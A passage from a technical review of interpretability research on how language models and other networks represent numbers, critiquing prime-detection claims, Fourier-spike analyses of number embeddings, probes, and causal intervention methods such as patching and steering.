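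Comparing a network with simple rules can also change how we interpret an impressive trend. In *Neural Prime Sieves*, Kakkar (2026) gave a network the remainders of a known prime modulo 6, 30, 210 and 2,310, its distance from the previous prime, and some other quantities. One task was to distinguish twin primes, which differ from another prime by 2, from isolated ones. The network was trained on primes up to 10⁹. In tests, it recognised 81% of isolated primes near 5 × 10⁸ and 98% of those near 10¹⁶, which Kakkar interprets as the learned boundary becoming sharper.

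Over the same range, however, the share of twin primes the network recognised fell from 94% to 53%. A rule that answers "twin" only when the previous prime is two below would recognise the larger prime in each pair, or half of the twin primes, and all of the isolated ones. Near 10¹⁶ the network does little better than this rule, so the remainders seem to contribute less and less.

Negative results should be checked against the same baselines as positive ones. In *Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution*, Kolpakov and Rocke (2024) trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on 18-bit integers written as binary digits. The model classified 34% of the primes as prime, but also 30% of the other numbers, so its predictions had a correlation of only 0.02 with primality. They conclude that machine learning does no better than guessing on primes. Yet the last binary digit shows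 whether a number is odd, and oddness has a correlation of 0.31 with primality on these integers. Decision trees should find that rule easily, so the fault probably lies in the training or the evaluation.

They also report that the true positive rate declines as the numbers get larger. They measure this rate as the share of all integers that the model correctly calls prime, so it falls because primes become rarer. The share of primes that the model recognised rose slightly, from 33.7% at 18 bits to 34.8% at 24 bits.

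### Is primality itself learnable?

Some early results suggested that networks could not learn primality at all, which would mean that every apparent prime detector was responding to some other property. *Deep-Learning the Landscape* (2017) trained a network to produce the nth prime from n, and the network got only 5 of the first 5,000 right. However, producing the nth prime is much harder than recognising a prime, since the answer has to be exact.

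Kolpakov and Rocke offer a theoretical reason, arguing that the sequence of prime and non-prime labels is almost impossible to compress for large ranges. But they concede that a program of a few lines can print the whole sequence. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) uses the shortness of that program to prove that the simplest network that fits the labels of a random sample of integers up to N would also classify most other integers in that range correctly, provided the sample is much larger than (ln N)². When N is one million, (ln N)² is only about 190. The theorem does not imply that ordinary training finds this network.

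There is better evidence of a real barrier for a related property, the Möbius function μ(n), which is 0 if n is not squarefree, and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors. Lowry-Duda's models predicted it correctly 51% of the time, compared with 39% for always answering 0, but the gain came entirely from detecting numbers that are not squarefree, and the models could not tell 1 from −1. *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021) reports the same failure for the Liouville function, which counts repeated prime factors separately and so is always 1 or −1. Standard methods predicted its value correctly half the time.

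Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, proved part of this. The theorem covers fully connected networks trained by gradient descent with added noise, where the inputs are either a number's remainders for many primes or its digits in a prime base. Such a network almost never beats the constant answer 0 by a useful margin unless the training time or precision grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs. It may still learn to detect squarefree numbers. The theorem doesn't cover transformers with learned embeddings and ordinary training, though Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too.

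Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory*, proved that a learner needs a number of examples proportional to the size of the range if it must succeed on every function in a large class containing the Möbius function. This does not show that learning the Möbius function alone takes that many examples.

A feature that detects small divisors can falsely match the Liouville function in a search over the integers up to 1,000. The function's correlation with any fixed set of remainders tends to zero over long ranges, but 1,000 integers are too few for that. Of the 228 integers up to 1,000 with no factor 2, 3, 5 or 7, the 164 primes have the value −1, while 63 products of two primes and the number 1 have the value 1. The rule "no factor 2, 3, 5 or 7" therefore correlates with the Liouville function at −0.23, which is enough to pass a corrected search of GPT-2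 Small.

### Composites without small factors

The best test of a supposed prime detector compares primes with composites that have no small factors. Up to 1,000, there are 164 primes above 7 and 63 composites with no factor of 2, 3, 5 or 7, starting with 121, 143 and 169. A feature that only detects divisibility by those four primes has the same value on all 227 numbers, while one that tracks primality separates the two groups.

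Partial correlation is a poor substitute. For example, a feature that detects numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3 still has a correlation of 0.37 with primality after controlling for divisibility by 2 and divisibility by 3 as separate variables, because the feature is not a weighted sum of the two.

This comparison removes small divisors as a confounder but makes size a stronger one. Composites without small factors are rare among small numbers, so the 63 composites average 597 and the 164 primes average 464. A feature equal to n correlates with primality at −0.21 within this set, nearly three times as strongly as over all the integers up to 1,000. The next table shows how this problem changes with the range. It also gives the difference between group averages, in standard deviations of the feature, that a single test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time.

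| Range | Primes above 7 | Composites without small factors | Correlation of n with primality | Detectable difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–1,000 | 164 | 63 | −0.21 | 0.42 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 135 | 95 | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| 1–10,000 | 1,225 | 1,059 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

The first range is already large enough to test a strong candidate. If a feature correlates with primality at 0.30 over all the integers up to 1,000, and primality alone is responsible, the group averages differ by about 0.80 standard deviations. For a feature that barely passed the search, at 0.15, the difference would be 0.40, and the test would detect it about three times in four. In a search of all 36,864 neurons using only the 227 numbers, a neuron would need a correlation of 0.31 to pass, so it is better to pick the candidates elsewhere first.

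Extending the range to 10,000 improves the precision more than threefold. But in models such as Llama 3, most of the added numbers take two tokens, so a change in the feature's behaviour at 1,000 may come from the tokenizer. Staying within 1,000 avoids this problem, and pairing each composite with a nearby prime that has the same last digit also removes most of the effect of size. For example, 121 can be paired with 131, and 961 with 971.

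A feature that detects larger divisors can still match primality within the control set. Of the set's 63 composites up to 1,000, 36 are divisible by 11 or 13, so a feature that detects only these two divisors correlates with primality at 0.67 across the set. The researcher can repeat the test with the other 27 composites, such as 17 × 19 = 323 and 29 × 31 = 899.

Every composite up to 1,000 has a prime factor of 31 or less, so a model that checks divisibility by each of these primes, while still accepting the primes themselves, computes primality on this range. The same procedure first fails at 1,369, which is 37². Testing the feature on larger composites with no small prime factors can show where its divisor checks stop.

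### Arithmetic or lists of primes?

A feature can pass all of these tests because the training data contained lists of primes. This may have happened with Ryskina and Knight's integer-sequence embeddings. Their primality probes reached 0.95 with the LSTM and 1.00 with FastText on the integers from 1,001 to 2,000.

Small divisors could explain the LSTM result, since checking prime factors up to 13 gives 94.1% accuracy and checking up to 17 gives 95.5%. To reach an accuracy that rounds to 1.00, a rule must check every prime up to 37. Yet the probe for divisibility by 3 was only 94% accurate on the FastText vectors with digit strings. It would be odd for those vectors to support checks for 29, 31 and 37 but not a reliable one for 3. Lists of primes are a simpler explanation, although the probe's errors could all fall on even numbers, where a prime detector doesn't need to check divisibility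 by 3.

The plain list of primes is probably not the source, because Ryskina and Knight's sequences contain 43 terms on average and the 43rd prime is 191. Sparser sequences reach larger numbers in fewer terms. For example, the primes that are one more than a square reach 1,297 at the 11th term and 1,601 at the 12th.

*Sloane's Gap* (2011) describes a gap in the distribution of how many times each number occurs in the encyclopedia, and attributes it partly to mathematicians' interest in numbers with certain properties. If primes are among those numbers, as one would expect, a feature that tracks only how often a number occurs in the encyclopedia will also correlate with primality.

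Word associations can also be enough to separate most primes from composites. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes a classifier that was not given a number's digits or divisors. It represented each number by how closely the number was associated on the web with five words, including "prime" and "composite". After training on 43 numbers, it reportedly classified 18 of 19 new ones correctly, with 110 as the only error. But it also classified 91 as prime, and 91 is 7 × 13, so the correct score is 17 out of 19.

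The rule "no factor 2, 3 or 5" would also have scored 17, failing on 49 and 91, the only composites in the test without any of those factors. The classifier got one of these two right. Two such numbers were too few to show whether it was detecting primes or only checking for small divisors.

If researchers can retrain the embeddings, they can test directly whether a result reflects arithmetic or which integers are listed together. FastText with digit strings can build a vector for an integer it has never seen, so they could delete every integer from 1,001 to 2,000 from the sequences, retrain the embeddings, and test the same probe on the deleted integers. If accuracy fell from 1.00 to about 0.87, the baseline, the original result would have depended on which numbers appeared alongside those integers in the sequences. If accuracy stayed well above 0.94, the vectors would have to contain information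 beyond the divisors up to 13.

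## Periodic features and remainders

Much of an apparent match to primality comes from a number's last digit, which repeats every ten integers. Features that depend on the last digit, parity or any other remainder repeat too. Researchers look for this repetition with the Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each.

### What a spike is

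For the embeddings e(n) of the integers from 0 to N − 1, Fu and colleagues compute

$$F_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\,\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi i\,kn}{N}\right).$$

The discrete Fourier transform multiplies each integer's embedding by a wave that completes k cycles over the range of N integers, then adds the results to get F_k. Patterns that repeat with the same period as the wave add up, and the rest largely cancels out. The wave's period is T = N/k, so with 1,000 integers, k = 100 corresponds to a period of 10 and k = 500 to a period of 2. F_k has one entry for each embedding dimension, and the sum of the entries' squared magnitudes is the power ‖F_k‖². Since k and N − k always have the same power, 1,000 integers give about 500 distinct frequencies.

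A repeating pattern can contain waves of several periods. A feature that is 1 on multiples of ten and 0 elsewhere has equal power at periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, which are the harmonics of 10. Peaks at 5 and 2 alongside one at 10 therefore don't count as separate discoveries. A wave whose period doesn't divide N falls between two frequencies. With period 3 and N = 1,000, only about 68% of the wave's power lands on the nearest frequency. Using 999 integers avoids this.

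Fu and colleagues define a spike at period T as a visible peak in power relative to neighbouring frequencies. The definition includes no significance test, and pure noise also has peaks. If an embedding dimension contains independent, normally distributed noise, its power at each frequency follows an exponential distribution. The median is 0.69 times the mean, and the largest of 500 values averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/500 ≈ 6.8 times the mean. The highest peak in such noise is therefore typically almost ten times the median.

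The correction depends on how the researcher chose the peak. For a period of 10 fixed in advance, power above 4.3 times the median is significant at the 5% level. If the researcher picks the highest of 500 peaks, the threshold is about 13 times the median. If the researcher also searches all 768 embedding dimensions of GPT-2 Small, it rises to 23 times.

Summing the power over dimensions makes chance peaks much smaller relative to the median, because peaks in different dimensions rarely fall on the same frequency. With 1,024 independent noise dimensions, the highest of the 500 sums is typically 10% above the median. But real embedding dimensions are correlated. If a few directions dominate, so that the vectors behave as if they had ten independent dimensions, the highest sum is about 2.3 times the median.

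A feature that drifts slowly along the number line also produces spectral power, even if it never repeats. If its lag-one autocorrelation is 0.99, its expected power at a period of 1,000 is more than 10,000 times the median of the spectrum, and at a period of 10 it is still about five times the median. A peak at 10 therefore has to stand out from nearby periods such as 9.9 and 10.1, not just from the median. Very long periods have few neighbours to compare with, so a peak there is weak evidence of repetition.

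### Spikes without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every model they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures, and the word vectors GloVe and FastText. The spikes also appear in their token counts, which involve no learning, because round numbers are more common than their neighbours.

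One study tested whether a spike in the Fourier spectrum of a model's number embeddings means that they encode remainders. It trained several models of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained a linear probe to predict n mod T, the remainder after dividing n by T, from the embedding of n. The transformer's embeddings reached κ = 0.96 for parity and 0.85 for the remainder modulo 10. Those of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network, reached 0.95 and 0.78. An LSTM's embeddings stayed at chance for every remainder, although they had more Fourier power than the transformer's at the harmonics of 10.

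Altering the training text showed more directly that spikes in the spectrum don't guarantee that probes can recover remainders. All the altered texts in the next table produced nearly the same spectrum, with the same spikes, but the probes' success varied widely.

| Training text for the transformer | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---:|
| Unchanged | 0.85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 0.77 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 0.72 |
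| Numbers cannot interact with each other | 0.45 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 0.41 |
| Number sequences swapped between documents | 0.29 |
| Each number redrawn at random from the overall frequencies | about 0 |

In the last row, neither the surrounding text nor the preceding numbers carry any information about a number, so a model can learn only how common each number is. This is enough to produce the spikes. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the token frequencies, so its embeddings may contain little about numbers besides their frequency. Chance therefore doesn't explain a spike at 10 in a language model's embeddings, but token frequency is a confounder that can explain it completely.

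The successful probes show more than the spectra do, but a low score can understate what an embedding contains. The transformer's probe for n mod 5 scored only 0.64, an accuracy of about 71%. Yet the probe for n mod 10 was right about 87% of the time, and n mod 10 determines n mod 5. This may be because n and n + 5 lie on opposite sides of a circle with period 10. A linear probe cannot favour two opposite points at once, so it needs a separate wave with period 5.

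### Why power is necessary but not sufficient

The Fu and colleagues paper includes a theorem about the relation between the spectrum and the probe. It adds up the power at all the harmonics of T, where T divides N:

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1}\lVert F_{\ell N/T}\rVert^2.$$

Integers with the same remainder form a residue class, and each class has an average embedding. The variance between these averages, summed over dimensions, is

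$$\operatorname{Tr}(S_B) = \frac{\Phi_T}{N}.$$

A remark in the paper prints this relation the other way round, but the proof has it in this form. If Φ_T is zero, all the classes have the same average, so no linear probe can separate them perfectly. A perfect probe would have to score class 0 highest on every member of class 0, and therefore on the class 0 average. It would also have to score class 1 highest on the class 1 average, which is the same point.

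The theorem's slightly broader claim, that no linear probe can beat chance without this power, is too strong. For example, a feature could have the values −1, −1 and 2 on three even integers and 1, 1 and −2 on three odd ones. Both averages are zero, but the rule "negative means even" is right for four of the six.

The other half of the theorem is that Φ_T can be as large as one likes while the best linear probe is barely better than guessing. The proof uses a one-dimensional embedding. Write n = r + Tm, where r is the remainder and m counts how many complete blocks of T come before n, and let

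$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

Every class contains the same values of m, so the term Bm shifts all the class averages equally and adds nothing to the power at the harmonics. That power depends only on A:

$$\Phi_T = \frac{A^2N(T^2-1)}{12}.$$

With T = 10, N = 1,000 and A = 1, it is 1,000 × 99/12 = 8,250, whatever the value of B.

| B | Φ₁₀ | Power at period 10 relative to its neighbours | Variance between classes | Variance within classes | Best linear accuracy |
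|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 8,250 | 100,000,000 | 8.25 | 0.0008 | 100% |
| 1 | 8,250 | 100 | 8.25 | 833 | 10.9% |
| 10 | 8,250 | 1 | 8.25 | 83,325 | 10.9% |

With B = 0.001, integers ending in 3 have values between 3 and 3.099, those ending in 4 have values between 4 and 4.099, and so on, so nine cut-off points separate the classes perfectly. With B = 1, ten integers share the value 50, one for each last digit (500, 491, 482 and so on). The spike is still much higher than its neighbours, but the probe classifies at most 109 of the 1,000 integers correctly.

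With B = 10, the embedding is n. This number line has as much power at the harmonics of 10 as the other two embeddings, but no spike, because the neighbouring frequencies have just as much. It also contains every remainder exactly, since a short program can compute n mod 10 from n, but a linear probe can't. A linear probe that performs at chance therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

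Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the probe can still recover the remainder. If one coordinate contains r + m and another contains m alone, subtracting the second from the first gives the remainder r exactly. The probe's success depends on whether some direction contains the remainder without much of the other variation. The power spectrum can't show whether such a direction exists, because it sums over all the dimensions.

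Fu and colleagues express this through the condition number of the within-class variation, the ratio of its largest to smallest variance across directions. For a given power, the best achievable ratio of between-class to within-class variance can differ by a factor of up to T − 1 times the condition number. The LSTM's condition number was 8,569, so for T = 10 the factor can reach about 77,000. When they added residual connections, which let each layer's input bypass the layer, the condition number fell to 1,048. The probe then reached κ = 0.85 for parity and 0.39 for n mod 10.

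### When periodic structure serves arithmetic

Interest in Fourier spectra began with a network that clearly used waves in its computation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Its embeddings had substantial power at only six of 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the range of 113 numbers.

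For each frequency, the embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w is 2π/113 times the number of cycles. The network combines them with the identity

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and its counterpart for the sine. Each candidate answer c then receives a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. The correct answer gets the maximum, 1, from every wave. One wave alone would barely single it out. At 14 cycles, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. But with equal weights, the five waves together give that wrong answer 1.4 and the correct one 5.

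Token frequency can't explain these spikes, because the training problems were a random sample of all pairs, which made all the numbers about equally common. The periods are also unrelated to decimal digits. For example, fourteen cycles over 113 numbers correspond to a period of about 8.07.

A spectrum depends on the order of the numbers. Earlier work on networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found power at all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this spread to the choice of transform. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then repeat. In this order, multiplying by 3 always moves one place along, so multiplication becomes addition of positions. When the numbers are arranged this way, the spectrum has only a few peaks. A flat spectrum in ordinary numerical order therefore does not prove that a network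 lacks periodic structure.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to ordinary language models. In GPT-2 XL, number embeddings had peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. After fine-tuning on addition, the model's scores for possible answers had peaks at about the same periods. All four researchers later co-wrote the paper on convergent evolution, in which they interpret spectra more cautiously.

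Zhou and colleagues propose that long waves locate the answer roughly and short waves determine its last digit. A wave with a period of 520 that peaks at the right answer, 108, is only 0.007% lower at 109, so a small error moves its peak to the wrong number. A wave with a period of 2 has opposite signs at 108 and 109, but it has the same value at 108 and 110.

They also trained GPT-2 Small on addition from scratch, and it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it pre-trained embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. Pre-trained embeddings evidently contain something useful for addition. The experiment transferred whole vectors, so it doesn't show that the useful part was periodic.

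Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activations of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B for each number *a* from 0 to 99 as a weighted combination of *a* and its sines and cosines with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, this combination traces a helix, which circles while moving steadily along a line. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not capture what the model uses for addition, so the functions are not flexible enough to work for every ordering.

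The period of 100 is the least certain part of the helix. It completes only one cycle over the numbers 0 to 99, and slow drift would look the same. Kantamneni and Tegmark are wary of low frequencies but kept this one partly because people write numbers in base 10.

Besides examining spectra, Nanda's and Zhou's groups each removed selected frequencies and measured the effect on the model's answers. Fu and colleagues understate the evidence from both groups when they cite them as examples of inferring modular structure from spectra. The criticism by Fu and colleagues does apply to anyone who reports only spectral peaks.

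Training on arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee periodic embeddings. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. Each output token was then a sum modulo 1,000, including any carry. The embeddings' spectra developed clear spikes, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When each number and each sum fitted into a single token, the spectra differed between random seeds and optimisers, and remainder probes stayed near chance.

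The base also mattered. Training in base 15 produced readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, whereas training in base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues suggest that a network can solve two smaller problems separately when the base has two different prime factors, as 10 and 15 do but 16 does not. Three bases are limited evidence for such a general explanation, but the results show that the favoured periods depend on the base.

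### Probes built from waves and digits

If embeddings contain periodic features, a probe built from sines and cosines should decode them better than a linear probe does. Kadlčík and colleagues' best probe assigns each integer a fixed code of sines and cosines. It learns to map an embedding to a comparable code, then outputs the integer whose code matches best.

This probe consistently beat a linear probe for n, one for log n, and a version that replaced the waves with binary digits. They interpret this as contradicting the claim that language models encode numbers linearly, but the comparison uses exact accuracy, a very demanding measure for a regression. A linear probe that explains 99% of the variation in n still has a typical error of 29, so its rounded answer is right only about 1.4% of the time. A linear direction can therefore exist alongside the waves, which supply the precision it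 lacks.

The binary version is a useful control because it has the same design. However, binary digits are poorly suited to vectors that change slowly from one number to the next, since 511 and 512 differ in all ten digits. A code made of overlapping bumps along the number line would better test whether the advantage comes from waves or just from smoothness.

OLMo 2 32B is the exception among these models. The probe did poorly on its embeddings, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic evidently doesn't require wave-like input embeddings, although later layers might still construct wave-like representations.

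Štefánik and colleagues let the probe learn the frequency, height and position of each wave, and applied it to activations from six models. The numbers came from ordinary text, including medical records and recipes, and the probe was tested on numbers absent from its training data. For most layers, wave-based probes recovered the exact number more than 90% of the time. Probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts did not transfer well to ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both.

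They also compared the strongest frequencies in the embeddings of eight models and found that the top 63 were the same in all of them. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement. This is a selection effect, but a harmless one, because two random sets of 63 out of 500 frequencies would share only about eight. Smoothness is a more serious alternative explanation. If embeddings change gradually from one number to the next in every model, the lowest frequencies will be among the strongest in all of them. The comparison with randomly chosen tokens doesn't rule this out, because those tokens have no natural order along which their embeddings could change gradually.

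Levy and Geva built probes for individual digits. For each digit t in base b, a probe maps the activation to the point (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)) on a circle, and the angle gives the digit. They used the numbers up to 2,000, with 200 held out at random, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was correct. In base 10, the average accuracy was 0.91 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B. In most other bases, it was about 0.2 or lower.

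This comparison is a strong control because the activations, the numbers and their smoothness are the same in every base. Base 2 is at a disadvantage because it needs up to 11 correct digits per number, but bases 9, 11 and 12 need up to four, as base 10 does, and they also did far worse than base 10.

The models' mistakes are consistent with this account. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers differed from the correct one in a single digit, often not the last. A model that computed only with approximate magnitudes would more often be off by 1 or 2.

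A digit probe cannot show whether a model represents the remainder modulo 10 or the written last digit, because the two are always equal. The same problem affects some of Fu and colleagues' results for numbers up to 999,999, which they read from a numeral's last token. That token always contains the last digit, so the nearly perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 are weak evidence of arithmetic. Remainders modulo 3 are more informative because they cannot be predicted from the last digit. Linear probes recover them almost perfectly from the single-token embeddings of Mamba-2.8B (κ = 0.99) and Llama 3 8B (κ = 1.00), but only partly from those of Llama 3.2 3B (κ = 0.74).

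### Mostly logarithmic, with exact remainders

Cacioli found that log-magnitude accounts for most of the variation in distances between number representations, but those representations can still encode remainders precisely. A probe's accuracy depends on the gaps between classes relative to the noise along the probe's direction, so a probe can read even a small signal perfectly if there is little enough noise.

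Suppose an embedding has three coordinates. One is 3 ln n, and the other two are 0.1 cos(2πn/10) and 0.1 sin(2πn/10), which place the last digit on a small circle. Over the integers from 1 to 1,000, the logarithm accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. Suppose each coordinate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Neighbouring digits on the circle are 0.062 apart, so the noise moves a number closer to the wrong digit only about 0.2% of the time, and a probe can identify the last digit with 99.8% accuracy.

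The logarithmic coordinate cannot distinguish 500 from 501, because it differs by only 0.006 between them, which is less than the noise. But it differs by about 0.06 between 501 and 511, which have the same position on the circle. In this range, the logarithmic coordinate and the position on the circle together usually identify the exact integer, although neither does so alone.

Engineers can also build such a mixture deliberately. The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) combines sines and cosines whose periods are powers of ten with a term for the logarithm of the number's size.

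## Changing the feature and watching the output

A feature can separate primes from composites that have no small factors and still not affect the model's answers. Correlations and probe accuracies show what a researcher can read from the activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to change the feature while the model is running and observe the output.

Zhu and colleagues found that probes could recover information the model apparently didn't use. In addition problems, the probes could recover a number's value from the activations at its digits and at every later position in the prompt. But replacing the activations at positions other than the digits and the last token hardly changed the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar findings for models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text, where the vectors often don't cause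 the answers.

### Three ways to intervene

Let w be a candidate primality direction of length 1, and let h be the activation vector at the token for 91. The feature's value is w·h. Each intervention in the table changes this value and leaves the component of h perpendicular to w unchanged.

| Intervention | New activation | What the researcher chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (w·h − m)w | a constant m, usually zero or the feature's average |
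| Patching from 97 | h + (w·h₉₇ − w·h)w | a second input, here 97 |
| Steering | h + αw | the size of the push, α |

Patching takes the most steps:

1. Run the model on "Is 97 prime?" and record the feature's value.
2. Run it on "Is 91 prime?" and record the feature's value and the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".
3. Run the second prompt again, but give the feature the value it had for 97, and let the later layers continue from there.
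4. Measure how far the gap has moved towards the one for 97, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the patch accounts for the whole difference.

The model has to answer both questions correctly to begin with, since otherwise there is no correct behaviour to transfer.

Ablation is simpler but easier to misread. Suppose the model relies entirely on w and answers "not prime" to every number when w is removed. Its accuracy on the integers from 1 to 1,000 then falls only from 100% to the majority-class baseline of 83.2%. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, it falls to 50%.

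### Controls for a primality feature

If w represents primality, changing it should affect the model's answers to questions about primes but not its answers to other questions. The next table lists the answers we would expect if the model used each direction for the property it is named after.

| Change to the activation for 91 | Is 91 prime? | Is 91 composite? | Is 91 odd? | Which is larger, 91 or 85? |
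|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | yes | yes | 91 |
| Primality, towards "prime" | yes | no | yes | 91 |
| A direction that promotes the word "yes" | yes | yes | yes | 91 |
| Magnitude, towards smaller | no | yes | yes | 85 |
| Parity, towards even | no | yes | no | 91 |
| Random direction, equal size | no | yes | yes | 91 |

The question about composites matters because a direction that only makes the model more likely to answer "yes" would pass the other tests. The magnitude and parity directions should each change the answer to the question about that property. If they change nothing, the researcher may have measured them badly, and they can't serve as controls.

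Parity needs care because pushing a prime such as 97 towards "even" may correctly make the model answer that it isn't prime. This problem doesn't arise with 91. Patching from 97 to 91 also guards against a direction that only follows divisibility by 2, 3 or 5, because such a direction has the same value for both numbers. Steering lacks this protection and can push a parity direction to a value more "odd" than any actual number produces, with unpredictable results.

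However, 91 is divisible by 7. To rule out a direction that encodes only divisibility by primes up to 7, the researcher can patch from the prime 127 to 121, which is 11².

The random control has to change the activation by as much as the original edit did, so the researcher should add a random vector of the same length as that change. Copying 97's value along a random direction as long as the candidate direction would hardly change the activation, and almost any candidate would look better by comparison. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically captures only 1/64 of the length of the difference between two activation vectors.

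Even that control may be too weak, because later layers may respond little to directions along which activations rarely vary. A stronger control is the difference between the activations for two composites, such as 77 and 85, rescaled to the same length. This is a realistic change from one number to another that should not turn a composite into a prime.

### Interventions on the value of a number

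In early layers of Mistral 7B, each digit of a number affects the sum separately. Zhu and colleagues gave the model 5678 + 1234 and replaced the activation at one digit of 5678 with the corresponding activation from 9999. When they replaced the third digit's activation at layer 8, the model output 6932, which is 5698 + 1234.

A probe at that digit can read the number so far, which is 567 in the original and 999 in the replacement. If the model had used that number, the patch would have had the same effect as changing 5678 to 9998, and the answer would have been 11,232. So the patch changed the digit from 7 to 9 but did not transfer the number so far.

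They also steered the model along the probe direction for its own answer, adding a vector of length 2 in six consecutive layers at every newly generated token. Steering layers 14 to 19 made the answer larger in 73% of 1,000 problems, far more often than adding a rescaled copy of the activation itself did.

"Larger" is a lenient criterion, since a disturbance that garbled the answer would also make it larger in many cases. The probe supports a more exact prediction. If its weights are W, a push of length α along W raises its estimate of log₂ n by α‖W‖, so a push in one layer should multiply the answer by

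$$2^{\alpha\lVert W\rVert}.$$

Pushing the other way should divide the number by the same factor. Comparing outputs with these predictions would show whether the direction works as a number line or just tends to produce bigger numbers.

### Patching the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, such as 23 + 45, and then on another with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the activation at the first number with their helix's approximation of the first run's activation, rather than with that activation itself. They measured how much this raised the score of the first sum's answer, averaged over 100 pairs of problems.

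The next table gives the largest rise at any layer. The principal components and the polynomial use as many dimensions as the helix, nine.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
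| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the whole activation. The polynomial controls for smoothness, because it can follow a slow curve along the number line but not the last digit. It recovers only 37%, so the periodic part matters. For division by 5, where the answer depends mostly on size, the polynomial does as well as the helix.

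The principal components beat the helix on three of the six tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may use further structure for tasks other than addition. Picking the best layer separately for each entry inflates the figures somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap between 7.21 and 3.09.

Removing the helix from the activation hurt addition about as much as removing the entire activation. This suggests that the model needs the helix to add, and the patching result suggests that the helix is nearly enough.

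They also tested how accurately a straight number line could add. A line fitted to GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99 explained 99.7% of the variation in the numbers' positions (R² = 0.997), which still leaves a typical error of about 1.6. For sums up to 100, adding two positions on that line and choosing the nearest answer gave the right sum less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the model.

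### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a maximum line width. The model must track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers intervened on this count, which never appears in the text.

A linear probe predicted this count with R² = 0.985, but the model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variance.

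Gurnee and colleagues removed this subspace from one early layer and, as a control, removed a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the count subspace made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. The other tokens therefore served as a second control, as the question "which is larger?" does for primality.

The researchers then changed the count itself. In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters. In three neighbouring early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. The model also represented a count at the previous word, so they changed that one to match. Making these changes within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

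They also tested their account of the mechanism without changing the activations. Some of the attention heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt disrupted the line break, as they had predicted.

For comparison, they inserted 180 two-character sequences. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly from code or other delimiters, were as disruptive as "@@" or nearly so. Sequences that received more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce the probability of a line break more.

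Informal experiments on a related feature gave conflicting results. Linear regression easily finds a direction in a model's embeddings that predicts the number of characters in each token. In one model, intervening on this direction strongly affected whether lines ended after 80 characters. In Pythia-70M, which can also predict line breaks, neither removing the direction nor adding to it made much difference.

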